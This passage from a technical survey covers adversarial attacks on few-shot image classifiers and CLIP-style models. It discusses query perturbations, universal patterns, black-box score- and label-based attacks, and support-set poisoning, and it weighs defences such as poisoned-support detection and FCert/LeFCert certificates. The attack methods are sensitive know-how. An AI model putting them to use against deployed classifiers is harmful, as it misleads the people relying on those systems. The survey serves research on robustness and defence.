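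The estimates are noisier when there are thousands of features. Suppose that the centres of two classes lie a distance Δ apart in a ProtoNet's feature space, and that the squared distance of a single picture from its class centre averages V. A prototype made from K pictures misses the centre by a squared distance of about V/K. If the attacker and the conservation group each draw K pictures per class, the directions between their prototypes have a cosine of about

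Δ² / (Δ² + 2V/K).

This is the fraction of the intended effect that remains when the attacker moves the query's features along the estimated direction. If 2V = Δ², it is 0.5 in a 1-shot task and 0.83 in a 5-shot task, so an attacker of the 1-shot learner has to move the features about twice as far. Even an attacker who knew the class centres exactly would reach only 0.71 in the 1-shot task, because the group's single photograph of each species is off centre. This loss may not hinder the attacker much at a budget of 8/255, since a quarter of that budget cut MAML's accuracy to about 3%.

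Some papers are unclear about what the attacker knows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning*, assume an attacker without access to the support set, but their attack maximises a loss that takes the support set as an input. They evidently mean that the attacker can't change the support images. The attack is white-box, and with a budget of only 0.01, or 2.55 brightness levels, it cut the accuracy of DN4, a learner that compares local features, from 70.88% to 0.80% on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet. For poisoned support images, *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (2020) reports that perturbations transferred less well to redrawn images of the target class.

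### Attacking the backbone alone

Many developers build on backbones that anyone can download. An attacker who has the backbone may not need to know the classes, because the attack can target the backbone's features instead of a label.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, chose one picture as a target and trained a generator to perturb other pictures so that the backbone gave them nearly the same features as the target. If the features match exactly, every head on that backbone gives the two pictures the same label, whatever support set produced the head. With a linear head, the labels also match if the difference in features is smaller than the distance from the target's features to the nearest decision boundary. To make the classifier output a particular wrong species, the attacker would use a photograph of that species as the target.

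Lei and colleagues tested ten backbones, all trained on CIFAR-10, with classifiers for three ten-class datasets. The table shows how often the classifier gave the target's label, averaged over the backbones.

| Attacker's pictures | CIFAR-10 classifier | STL10 classifier | Animals10 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 93.35% | 60.83% |
| STL10 | 99.31% | 94.79% | 88.63% |
| Animals10 | 99.43% | 95.43% | 97.74% |

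The 60.83% average covers results from 21.20% for one backbone to 98.25% for another. Using pictures similar to the victim's raised the average to 97.74%, so knowing what kind of picture the victim classifies helps the attacker. The victims were not few-shot learners, but the argument about matching features doesn't depend on how many examples the developer used to fit the head. The argument holds only approximately for CNAPs and MAML, which change the backbone for each task.

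An attacker who only wants an error can push the features away from their original values. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, subtract the average features of a set of pictures, then use PGD to make the altered picture's features point as far as possible from the original ones. A ProtoNet is a simple example of why this can work with any support set. Let z be the query's features after the subtraction, and assume that the prototypes c_k, shifted in the same way, all have the same length. The nearest prototype is then the one with the largest product c_k·z. If the attacker turns z into −z, which doesn't require knowing the prototypes, every product changes sign and the class that ranked first now ranks last. This moves the features farther than a white-box attack needs to, since a white-box attacker only has to cross the nearest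 boundary.

The comparison by Pulfer and colleagues is consistent with this. Attacks computed for one task did the most damage there but transferred poorly to other tasks, while the attack on the features harmed both classification and segmentation. They set the root-mean-square size of the changes at about 2.55 brightness levels. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a similar attack on CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. The attack disrupts the model's attention as well as its final features.

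### One pattern for every query

A *universal perturbation* is a pattern that the attacker computes once and adds to any query in any task. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) introduces AdvEncoder, which computes one from a public backbone without access to the data used to train either the backbone or the victim's classifier.

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generate Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Few-Shot Learning*, tested universal perturbations on few-shot learners with a budget of 10/255. An older method had fooled ordinary classifiers on 89.43% of images. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, it fooled a learner that fits a new head to each task on only 40.94%. It couldn't attack ProtoNets or R2-D2 because it needs a fixed classifier. Hu and colleagues traced the drop to differences between the attacker's task and the victim's tasks, which have new classes and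 a different number of classes and examples.

Their own method has the attacker practise on invented tasks:

1. Draw 5-way 1-shot tasks from a substitute dataset, such as CIFAR-FS.
2. Compute a prototype for each class with the public backbone.
3. Train a generator to produce one pattern that makes the practice queries land nearer to the wrong prototypes.

The table shows how the success rate on miniImageNet rose as the method was built up, again for the learner that fits a new head.

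| How the attacker computes the pattern | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| With the classifier from the backbone's own training | 65.07% | 61.73% |
| With a linear head for each practice task | 70.87% | 68.87% |
| With prototypes for each practice task | 80.04% | 77.69% |
| With prototypes and an adjusted loss | 81.56% | 79.00% |

The attacker doesn't need to know the adaptation rule. Patterns computed with prototypes fooled ProtoNets on 69.03% of 1-shot queries. They also fooled R2-D2, which uses ridge regression, on 70.34%, and ANIL, a version of MAML that adapts only the head, on 77.84%. The lowest rate in this group was 58.94%, for Baseline++.

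If a pattern swamped every picture, a 5-way learner would give all queries the same label and be wrong 80% of the time. The highest success rate in the main results is only slightly above that, at 81.63%, so a good universal pattern reduces a learner to roughly chance accuracy, while a perturbation tailored to each query can reduce accuracy to zero. Hu and colleagues define success only as fooling the classifier, so some of the successes may be queries that the learner gets wrong without any attack.

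Evidence is mixed on whether the choice of substitute images matters. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports that this choice made little difference to attacks on ordinary classifiers. In 1-shot tests by Hu and colleagues, replacing CIFAR-FS with the backbone's own training images raised the attack's success rate against R2-D2 from 70.34% to 77.22% but left the rate against ProtoNets almost unchanged.

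Keeping the support set secret therefore gives little protection when the backbone is public and frozen. It can still make an attack less reliable, as the 21.20% and 58.94% results show.

### A substitute backbone

If the backbone is secret, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a different network and hope that it transfers. Goldblum and colleagues tried this on 5-shot CIFAR-FS, using seven steps of PGD on an adversarially trained ResNet-12. They tested the perturbed images on three versions of R2-D2: one undefended, one whose backbone was adversarially trained in the ordinary way on all the meta-training classes at once ("robust transfer"), and one meta-trained with perturbed queries ("adversarial querying").

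| Version of R2-D2 | Clean accuracy | Perturbations from ResNet-12 | White-box, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Robust transfer | 53.26% | 42.02% | 33.33% |
| Adversarial querying | 69.25% | 59.68% | 44.80% |

Hiding the weights helped the two defended learners but not the undefended one. The adversarially queried learner lost 9.6 points to the transferred perturbations, compared with 24.5 to the white-box attack. The robust-transfer model lost 11.2 points instead of 19.9. This was a larger share of its white-box loss, perhaps because Goldblum and colleagues had trained the substitute in the same way. Part of the difference between the two attacks comes from the number of steps.

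The transfer test also checks for masked gradients. If hardening had only masked the gradients, perturbations from another network might have done more damage than the white-box attack, but they did less. But the test probably helped the attacker a lot. The ResNet-12 needed a head for each 5-way task, which presumably came from the victim's own support set. The 0.00% is therefore evidence only about an attacker who lacks the weights, not one who also lacks the support set.

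The attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) computes a universal pattern on CLIP from public images, the name of the class the attacker wants and the names of the other classes. It uses neither the victim's model nor its dataset. For the frog classifier, the attacker would need the names of the five species.

### Learning from the model's answers

An attacker who can send images to the adapted classifier and read its predictions does not need access to the backbone or the support set, because the predictions depend on both.

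In a *score-based* attack, the classifier returns a score or probability for each class. Let m(x) be the gap between the two highest probabilities. The attacker adds small random changes μu_i to the picture, observes how m responds, and estimates its gradient as

average over i of [(m(x + μu_i) − m(x)) / μ] × u_i.

The attacker then takes PGD steps that reduce m. Measuring the slope of m separately for every pixel value in a miniImageNet picture would take 21,169 model calls per step, so efficient attacks exploit the structure of images. Square Attack, a component of AutoAttack, changes a random square of the picture and keeps the change if m falls.

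*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) measured how many calls score-based attacks need to fool undefended classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 calls per picture and a perturbation budget of 0.05. Square Attack fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier on 99.38% of pictures, averaging 112 calls per success, and an ImageNet ResNet-50 on 99.47%, averaging 134. Two other attacks on the CIFAR-10 model averaged 186 and 230 calls. In *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026), Square Attack with up to 2,500 calls reduced the accuracy of three ImageNet classifiers to 1.6%, 3.1% and 15.1% on pictures they had initially classified correctly.

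These classifiers had fixed categories, but the method applies directly to few-shot learners. It needs only the gap between the top two class scores, which an attacker can compute for any 5-way learner that returns scores. Transductive learners are harder to probe because the other pictures in the batch also affect the scores.

A *label-based* attack works even if the service returns only the name of a species. The attacker picks a direction that moves every pixel up or down by the same amount r, then uses a binary search to find the smallest r that changes the label. Next, the attacker reverses the direction for a block of pixels, keeps the reversal if the required r falls, and repeats this with smaller and smaller blocks. In the two-pixel example, brightening the first pixel and darkening the second never changes the label, but after the second pixel's direction is reversed, the label changes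 at r = 0.05. Each binary search needs seven calls to narrow a range of 0.5 to one brightness level, so the number of calls grows quickly as the attacker tests more directions.

In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of calls by choosing the starting direction from the frequencies in the picture, which takes no calls, and by reversing connected regions instead of equal blocks. They aim for fewer than 100 calls and report higher success rates than earlier label-based attacks, including on CLIP and commercial services.

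### Detecting or misleading the search

A service can record past inputs and look for the long run of near-identical pictures that such a search produces. Fu and colleagues note that this limits the number of calls an attacker can make, so attackers have a reason to use fewer. The attack by Liu and colleagues evaded one such detector, Blacklight, every time.

Other defences alter the scores but keep the predicted label. One of them, AAA, makes the gap between the top two classes appear to grow where it is really shrinking. With AAA, one ImageNet classifier kept 61.7% accuracy under the ordinary Square Attack, but accuracy fell to 41.5% when Fu and colleagues reversed the search whenever it stalled.

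Their own defence breaks the relation between the true and the reported gap into many short pieces, so that searching in either direction is unreliable. The same classifier kept 66.3% accuracy under the most damaging of four search tactics. But that tactic, which sometimes accepts a worse picture, is weak even against the undefended classifier, which it left at 61.5%, compared with 3.1% under the ordinary attack. A better adaptive attack might therefore do much more damage.

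Javeri and colleagues choose the altered scores so that the attacker estimates a misleading gradient direction. This cut Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.38% to 30.71%. Their adaptive tests are also weak. The better of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 30.12% of ImageNet pictures with a vision transformer, less than the 33.83% that the ordinary Square Attack had reached under the max norm. The other averages repeated answers to remove randomness, which wastes queries against a defence that always gives the same answer.

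Neither defence stops an attacker who ignores the scores and uses only the predicted label. Fu and colleagues say their own defence has no effect on label-based attacks because it never changes the predicted label.

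## What changes when the support set is perturbed instead

Oldewage and colleagues write the query attack and the support attack in almost the same symbols:

- query attack: maximise L(f(x* + δ, g(x, y)), y*) over δ
- support attack: maximise L(f(x*, g(x + δ, y)), y*) over δ

The limit on δ is the same in both cases. But in the support attack, which Oldewage and colleagues call *adversarial support poisoning*, x* is a whole batch of labelled pictures of the same classes, which they call the *seed query set*. The attacker maximises the loss on this batch, hoping that the classifier will also fail on pictures the attacker has never seen.

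Both attacks can use PGD, but with different gradients. In the query attack, dψ/dδ is zero. When the support set is perturbed instead, δ affects the loss only through ψ, so the gradient is ∂L/∂f · ∂f/∂ψ · dψ/dδ, and the attacker has to differentiate through the adaptation.

### Cost, reach and access

| | Query attack | Support attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | One test picture | Some support pictures, before adaptation |
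| Data needed | The picture and a label for it | The support set and labelled pictures of the same classes |
| Model access (white-box) | The adapted classifier | The classifier and an adaptation step with usable gradients |
| Computation | One adaptation in total | One adaptation per attack step |
| Reach | One prediction | All later predictions in the task |

The extra computation depends on the learner. A ProtoNet's backbone doesn't change during adaptation, so the attacker can compute the features of the seed queries once and store them. Each step then takes one forward and one backward pass per poisoned picture. Poisoning five frog photographs with 100 steps takes 500 gradient computations, compared with 7,500 for attacking all 75 queries one by one. In Simple CNAPs, the support set also alters the backbone, so every step has to process the seed queries again. MAML is the most difficult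 of the three to handle because the gradient has to pass back through every adaptation step, which requires second derivatives.

A support attack affects more predictions, but the attacker can't tailor it to each one. In the two-pixel example, suppose the attacker darkens both pixels of all four support pictures by 0.06. Both prototypes move by the same amount, which has the same effect as brightening every query by 0.06. The query at (0.4, 0.5) changes from A to B, as it did under the query attack, and so does any other class A query with a small enough margin. But class B queries are now further from the boundary, whereas a query attacker would darken them to bring them closer.

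The effect also depends on the share of pictures poisoned. If the attacker alters only one of the two pictures in each class, the prototypes move half as far, so the same effect requires twice the perturbation budget.

### Meta-Attack

An attacker who has no images to use as seed queries can use the clean support set instead, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) did in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*. Their method, usually called Meta-Attack, lets the learner adapt to the altered support set, measures the learner's loss on the clean one, and changes the altered images to raise that loss.

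They also limited how many pictures the attacker may alter. In a 5-way 5-shot task there are 53,130 ways to choose five of the 25 support pictures, so they used a greedy search. It tries each picture alone, keeps the one that does the most damage, then looks for the best picture to add, and repeats until it has five. This takes 115 runs of the attack.

The table gives MAML's accuracy on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet with a budget of 8/255. Xu and colleagues included only tasks on which MAML had done reasonably well before the attack.

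| Pictures altered, out of 25 | MAML with 1 adaptation step | MAML with 10 adaptation steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 22.8% |

Random noise of the same size barely changed these accuracies. With ten altered pictures, MAML did worse than a network that started from random weights and adapted to the clean support set (23.4% with one step and 27.5% with ten), so the attack cancelled the benefit of meta-training. Accuracy again held up better on Omniglot, falling from 99.9% to 62.4% with ten adaptation steps and ten altered drawings, even though the budget was 0.3.

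Xu and colleagues also attacked a single class. Altering all five of its support images cut MAML's accuracy on that class to around 10%. Altering only support images from a different class still harmed MAML but hardly affected ProtoNets. This fits the way ProtoNets adapt, since altering the dog images, for example, doesn't move the cat prototype. To get cat queries misclassified as dogs, the attacker would have to move the dog prototype closer to them than the cat prototype is.

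Oldewage and colleagues were not the first to poison trained few-shot classifiers, though they wrote in 2022 that, to the best of their knowledge, they were. They had introduced adversarial support poisoning in a workshop paper, *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2021), but Xu and colleagues' Meta-Attack is older still. Meta-Attack is the same kind of attack, since it alters support images after meta-training, differentiates through the adaptation and aims to lower accuracy on unseen queries. *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* had also attacked support sets by 2022, and it credits Xu and colleagues. The 2022 paper adds a simple baseline and tests of whether the attack works on a different model, which Xu and colleagues had left for future work.

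### The swap attack

The baseline is the *swap attack*, which avoids differentiating through the adaptation:

1. Adapt the learner to the clean support set.
2. Perturb some labelled queries with an ordinary query attack, each one separately.
3. Put these pictures into the support set with their correct labels.
4. Let the learner adapt again, and test it on new queries.

Oldewage and colleagues expected this to be much weaker than joint poisoning, in which the attacker optimises all the pictures together. They tested both on Simple CNAPs with META-DATASET, using a budget of 0.05 and 100 steps. The attacker could alter pictures in every class but only 20% of the shots. The number of classes varies between tasks, so chance accuracy is not always 20%.

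| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Joint poisoning, seed queries | Joint poisoning, new queries | Swap, new queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| VGG Flower | 89.1% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 78.7% |
| Quick Draw | 74.1% | 32.8% | 41.3% | 57.7% |
| MNIST | 90.3% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 85.8% |

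When the attacker knew the model, joint poisoning was far stronger than the swap attack. On Aircraft, it removed 91% of the learner's accuracy on new queries, while the swap attack removed 17%. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, at 86% and 53%. Joint poisoning did more damage on the seed queries than on new ones, so it had partly overfitted to the seed queries, but most of the effect carried over. It was least effective on MNIST and Quick Draw, a set of drawings.

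A simple model of a ProtoNet head shows why 20% is a difficult share for the attacker. Take two classes with feature centres a and b, and suppose the attacker poisons a fraction p of the pictures in each. The attacker moves the features of each poisoned picture towards the other class's centre by s times the distance between the centres, so s = 1 puts them exactly on that centre. The prototypes become

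- for A: a + ps(b − a)
- for B: b − ps(b − a)

Suppose an attacker poisons a fraction p of each class's support images, shifting their features towards the other class by s times the distance between the two class means. The means move towards each other, but the boundary stays halfway between them, so no label changes until they cross, which happens when ps > 1/2. If the whole support set is poisoned, s only has to exceed 0.5. If 20% is poisoned, s has to exceed 2.5, so the attacker must push the features well past the other class. With Simple CNAPs, an attacker who perturbs the support images jointly has another option, because the poisoned images also affect the scales and shifts inside the backbone.

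### Poisoning a model the attacker cannot see

The advantage of joint poisoning disappeared when the victim used a different backbone. Oldewage and colleagues computed the attacks on Simple CNAPs using an 18-layer network, A, with FiLM layers. They then tested the poisoned support sets on A with the FiLM layers switched off, and on a second network, B, trained similarly but without FiLM layers. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 0.3, six times the budget used above.

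| Victim | Share poisoned | Clean accuracy | Joint poisoning | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with FiLM (attacked directly) | All | 54.2% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| A with FiLM (attacked directly) | Half | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| A without FiLM | All | 50.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| A without FiLM | Half | 50.5% | 32.7% | 28.2% |
| B without FiLM | All | 39.1% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| B without FiLM | Half | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |

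With half of the support set poisoned, the results of the two attacks on network B differed by one point, with 95% intervals of ±2.0 and ±1.6 points, so there is no sign of a real difference. Switching off the FiLM layers raised network A's accuracy under joint poisoning from 3.6% to 32.7%. Both attacks transferred well only when the attacker controlled the whole support set, which is unlikely in practice.

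Oldewage and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that the networks arrange pictures differently in feature space, so a set of pictures designed to move one model's boundaries may not move the other's in the same way. The other is overfitting, in which the attack relies on details of the first model or on the particular clean pictures that accompany the poisoned ones. They tried several remedies.

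*Relabelling* addresses the mismatch by computing the attack with the victim's own labels for the support pictures, so that the substitute model's boundaries resemble the victim's. *Shuffling* addresses overfitting to the support set by replacing the clean pictures with others while the attack is running. *Dropout* addresses overfitting to the model by randomly disabling or disturbing the FiLM parameters. The table shows network B's accuracy under each remedy, with half of the support set poisoned.

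| Remedy | Joint poisoning | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| Relabelling | 19.2% | 21.4% |
| Shuffling | 30.0% | 31.0% |
| Dropout of whole blocks | 29.7% | 31.5% |
| Dropout of single layers | 26.5% | 30.5% |
| Gaussian dropout | 27.1% | 29.9% |

Relabelling clearly helped, but about equally for both attacks. The other remedies made little difference. A fourth remedy, the *hot start*, uses half the steps for a query attack and half for joint poisoning, in case the query attack finds a region that transfers better. On ImageNet, it did no better than joint poisoning alone.

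Oldewage and colleagues conclude that joint poisoning never transferred significantly better than the swap attack. With dropout of single layers, however, the results were 26.5 ± 1.8% and 30.5 ± 1.5%, which suggests that joint poisoning has a small real advantage. The swap attack did better on ImageNet, where it left network B with 35.7% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, against 41.8% for joint poisoning. But it lowered the accuracy of the model it was designed for by only three points and that of another model by 17, although attacks usually work best on the model they target. The paper does not explain this, so the ImageNet comparison deserves less weight.

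Based on these results, an attacker who can't see the victim's backbone has little reason to put extra effort into joint poisoning, because ordinary adversarial examples do about as much damage when placed in the support set.

### Detecting a poisoned support set

A defender can inspect the support set before using it and compare the several pictures of each class. In *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021) found that poisoned pictures of a class are suspiciously consistent with each other. They altered all five support pictures of one class, then used four of them to classify the fifth. On miniImageNet, a ProtoNet classified the held-out picture correctly 67.9% of the time when the pictures were clean and 99.9% of the time when they were poisoned. The poisoned pictures had moved together in feature space, away from the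 real members of their class.

High agreement alone is not proof of an attack, since an easy class also produces it. The detector therefore tests whether the agreement survives a mild change to the pictures:

1. Set aside one of the class's support pictures.
2. Pass the others through a filter that removes fine detail.
3. Compute the learner's scores for the picture set aside, once with the filtered pictures as support and once with the originals.
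4. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores, and flag the class if the total exceeds a threshold.

Filtering should hardly matter for clean pictures, but it disrupts a delicate perturbation. The best filter was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce each picture along with its features. Tan and colleagues measured detection by the probability that a poisoned set scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The autoencoder reached at least 0.997 against PGD with a budget of 12/255, on all three learners and both datasets, and between 0.942 and 0.999 against a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. A simple median filter did nearly as well. Other filters were unreliable. Reducing the number of brightness levels gave 0.057 in one test, which means that clean sets nearly always scored higher than poisoned ones.

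Detection was weaker when the attacker poisoned only one of the five pictures, partly because that picture might be the one set aside and so escape the filter. The attack also did less damage in that case. The method can't be used on 1-shot tasks, which have no second picture to compare. The attacks in these tests weren't designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for pictures that mislead the learner both before and after filtering, and these results don't show how well the detector would detect them.

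### Certificates

A certificate proves that no support attack of a given size can change a prediction. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024), the first such method for few-shot classifiers, replaces the prototype with a trimmed average of distances. For each class, it computes the distance from the query's features to those of each of the K support pictures, discards the m smallest and m largest distances, and averages the rest. It then predicts the class with the lowest average.

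Suppose the five distances for one class are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and m = 1. The trimmed average is (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3. An attacker who can replace one picture with anything can raise the average to at most (3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4, by turning the smallest distance into the largest. Similarly, the attacker can lower the average to 2 but no further. The prediction cannot change if the winning class's highest possible average is below the lowest possible average of every other class. The calculation is also exact, in that an attacker who can poison one more picture than the certificate allows can force a change of label or a tie.

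This guarantee covers any alteration, including a completely different picture, and takes almost no compute. But it needs several examples per class, because m must be less than half of K.

*LeFCert*, from *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025), extends the idea to CLIP and similar models by also using the class names. The support attacker can't alter these names, so the classifier always has some clean evidence. The table shows *certified accuracy*, the share of queries that the classifier labels correctly and whose labels provably wouldn't change under the attack. The tasks are 5-way 10-shot, and the attacker may replace any three of the 50 support pictures.

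| Dataset | FCert, clean | FCert, 3 poisoned | LeFCert, clean | LeFCert, 3 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 88% | 72% | 98% | 96% |
| tieredImageNet | 92% | 70% | 98% | 92% |
| CUB (birds) | 96% | 66% | 96% | 84% |

Each figure comes from only 50 queries, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the gain from the class names is large on all three datasets. Both methods drop to zero with five poisoned pictures. The attacker can put all five in one class, and the trimming removes at most four from each end.

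Lai and colleagues also tightened the calculation for a group of queries. An ordinary certificate allows for a different worst-case poisoned set for each query, but a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. With four poisoned pictures, accounting for this raised certified accuracy on tieredImageNet from 71% to 85%.

Another variant can certify larger numbers of poisoned pictures by limiting how much each one may change. With seven of the 50 poisoned, it certified 48% on tieredImageNet, where the other methods certified nothing. However, the limit is very strict, allowing each picture a change with a Euclidean length of at most 0.1. If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour picture by 8/255 gives a length of about 12. This variant also took about an hour to process 50 queries, compared with five seconds for the basic method.

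### Why these certificates do not cover a perturbed query

FCert and LeFCert treat the query as fixed. Their proofs allow a few of the distances between the query and the support images to change, but rely on the rest staying the same. Perturbing the query changes all of these distances, including those to clean support images.

In the two-pixel example, suppose class A has five support pictures at (0.3, 0.3), class B has five at (0.7, 0.7), and FCert discards the two smallest and two largest distances in each class. The query at (0.4, 0.5) has a squared distance of 0.05 to every A picture and 0.13 to every B picture. Even if an attacker replaces four of the ten pictures, two in each class, the trimmed average stays at or below 0.05 for A and at or above 0.13 for B, so FCert certifies the label A against this attack.

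If the attacker leaves the support set clean and instead brightens both pixels of the query by 0.06, the squared distances become 0.0932 to every A picture and 0.0772 to every B picture, so the label changes to B. FCert also certifies this wrong label against the same four replacements, because 0.0772 is less than 0.0932 and trimming still removes the poisoned pictures. The certificate only proves that a prediction is stable when the support set changes, so a certified prediction can still be wrong, and a slightly different query could still change it.

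The self-similarity detector doesn't cover perturbed queries either, since it inspects only the support set. A defender who expects both attacks needs a separate defence for the queries, or one that covers both. Wang, Zou and Jia suggest combining FCert with an existing certificate against adversarial examples. Oldewage and colleagues reported in a 2021 workshop paper that a form of adversarial training made few-shot learners significantly more robust to both poisoning and evasion, although without a guarantee.

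## The attack on models that adapt through adapters, prompts or context

Most few-shot adaptation now starts from a large pretrained model instead of a meta-trained one. The query attack keeps the same objective:

maximise L(f(x* + δ, g(x, y)), y*) over δ, within the budget.

Only the adaptation procedure g differs. The table shows what it produces in each case.

| Model and method | What g produces | What stays fixed |
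|---|---|---|
| CLIP with prototypes or a linear head | One vector per class | Both encoders |
| CLIP with learned prompts | Extra input tokens for an encoder | The encoders' weights |
| CLIP with low-rank adaptation | Small corrections to the weight matrices | The original weights |
| Anomaly detector on a vision model | A store of features from normal images | The image encoder |
| TabPFN and TabICL (tables) | An internal representation of the labelled rows | All weights |
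| Transformer that learns from examples in its input | An internal representation of the examples | All weights |

The last two have no separate training step. The model receives the labelled examples and the query together, but these transformers block the examples from attending to the query. The examples' representation is therefore the same whatever the query contains, so dψ/dδ is zero, as it was for ProtoNets and MAML.

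### Image-text models

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar features. To classify frogs without any support images, a developer encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a tree frog" for each species. The score of class c is

s_c = cos(φ(x), t_c) / γ,

where φ(x) is the picture's feature vector, t_c is the feature vector of the phrase and γ is a small constant called the temperature.

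A small γ turns small differences in cosine into large differences in probability. Suppose γ = 0.01 and the cosine is 0.30 for the right species and 0.27 for the runner-up. The right species is then about 20 (e³) times as probable as the runner-up. If the two phrases have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, turning the picture's feature vector by less than three degrees is enough to make the two species equally likely. The high probability is therefore a poor measure of how much the attacker has to change the picture.

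Lai and colleagues describe several ways to add information from support images. One is to average their features into prototypes, as in a ProtoNet. CoOp replaces the fixed words of the phrase with learned tokens, CLIP-Adapter trains small extra layers on top of the features, and LP++ trains a vector w_c for each class and blends it with the class name:

s_c = φ(x) · (w_c + α_c t_c).

With J as the Jacobian of the features, the attacker's gradient for LP++ is

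gradient of (s_j − s_y) = Jᵀ[(w_j + α_j t_j) − (w_y + α_y t_y)].

The support images affect w and α but not t. If the blend relies heavily on the class names, an attacker who knows the names can compute most of this gradient without seeing any support images. LeFCert uses a similar blend. Learned text prompts change the t vectors but not J.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also changes J. It replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where A and B are much smaller matrices and W₀ stays frozen. If W₀ is 768 × 768 and BA has rank 2, the developer trains 3,072 numbers instead of 589,824. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. The developer can use LoRA to make the encoder less sensitive to small pixel changes, which a new head cannot do.

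### Hardening CLIP with a few images

The usual defence is to attack the support images during adaptation and fit the prompts or corrections to the attacked images, so that the adapted model is more robust to perturbed queries.

*Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced FAP, which learns prompts in this way. The paper found that fixed text prompts matched attacked images poorly when there were few examples. Results improved when the researchers used 32 images per class instead of 16 and inserted prompts into 12 layers instead of 9, but they made both changes together, so the benefit of the extra images is unclear.

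*Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a later method, ER-APT. With 16 images per class, it had the highest robust accuracy on 10 of 11 datasets and beat FAP by 1.61 points on average. When prompts were trained on some of the classes in each dataset and tested on the others, ER-APT led on the new classes by 4.3 points on clean images and 4.43 on attacked ones, so some of the robustness carried over to classes without any support images.

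Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, applied the same idea to LoRA. Their method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, alternates between changing the perturbation to raise the loss and changing the LoRA matrices A and B to lower it. They tested two versions of CLIP on eight datasets and report much better robustness to FGSM and PGD, with a small drop in clean accuracy. They also note that adversarially trained prompts sometimes do worse on clean images than CLIP with no support images.

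Their comparison with prompt methods deserves some caution because they took the other methods' results from an earlier paper, and implementations of the same attack can differ. The printed algorithm also uses one perturbation for the whole batch, which resembles a universal perturbation more than an attack tailored to each image. Their proof shows that training converges to a stationary point, but this doesn't guarantee robustness. The proof also assumes that the loss has a single peak as the perturbation varies, whereas Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks in ordinary image classifiers.

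### A detector that knows only normal images

A few-shot learner in a factory may have to find defects after seeing only a few good products. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) attacked a detector of this type built on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels.

The detector divides each normal support image into small patches and stores their features as ψ. For each patch of a new image, it finds the nearest stored patch and records the distance. The image's anomaly score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances, so a small scratch can raise the score even if the rest of the product looks normal.

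The results use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose two normal images score 0.2 and 0.3 and two defective ones score 0.5 and 0.6. The defective image scores higher in all four pairs, so the AUROC is 100%. If an attack changes the normal scores to 0.4 and 0.6 and the defective ones to 0.3 and 0.5, the defective image scores higher in only one of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 25%.

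Random scores give 50%. A value below 50% means that normal images usually look more suspicious than defective ones. The inspector can't fix this by reversing the ranking, because unattacked images would then be ranked wrongly.

### Attacking a nearest-neighbour score

The nearest stored patch can change at every step of the attack, and Khan and Krawczyk argue that this makes the gradient too noisy for PGD. They therefore attack a smooth substitute:

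1. Take 50 normal images that are not in the support set and compute the true nearest-neighbour distance for their patches.
2. Train a small three-layer network, the DistanceProbe, to predict log(1 + distance) from a patch's features.
3. Run PGD through the encoder and the DistanceProbe, raising the predicted distances for normal patches and lowering them for defective ones.
4. Score the altered image with the real detector.

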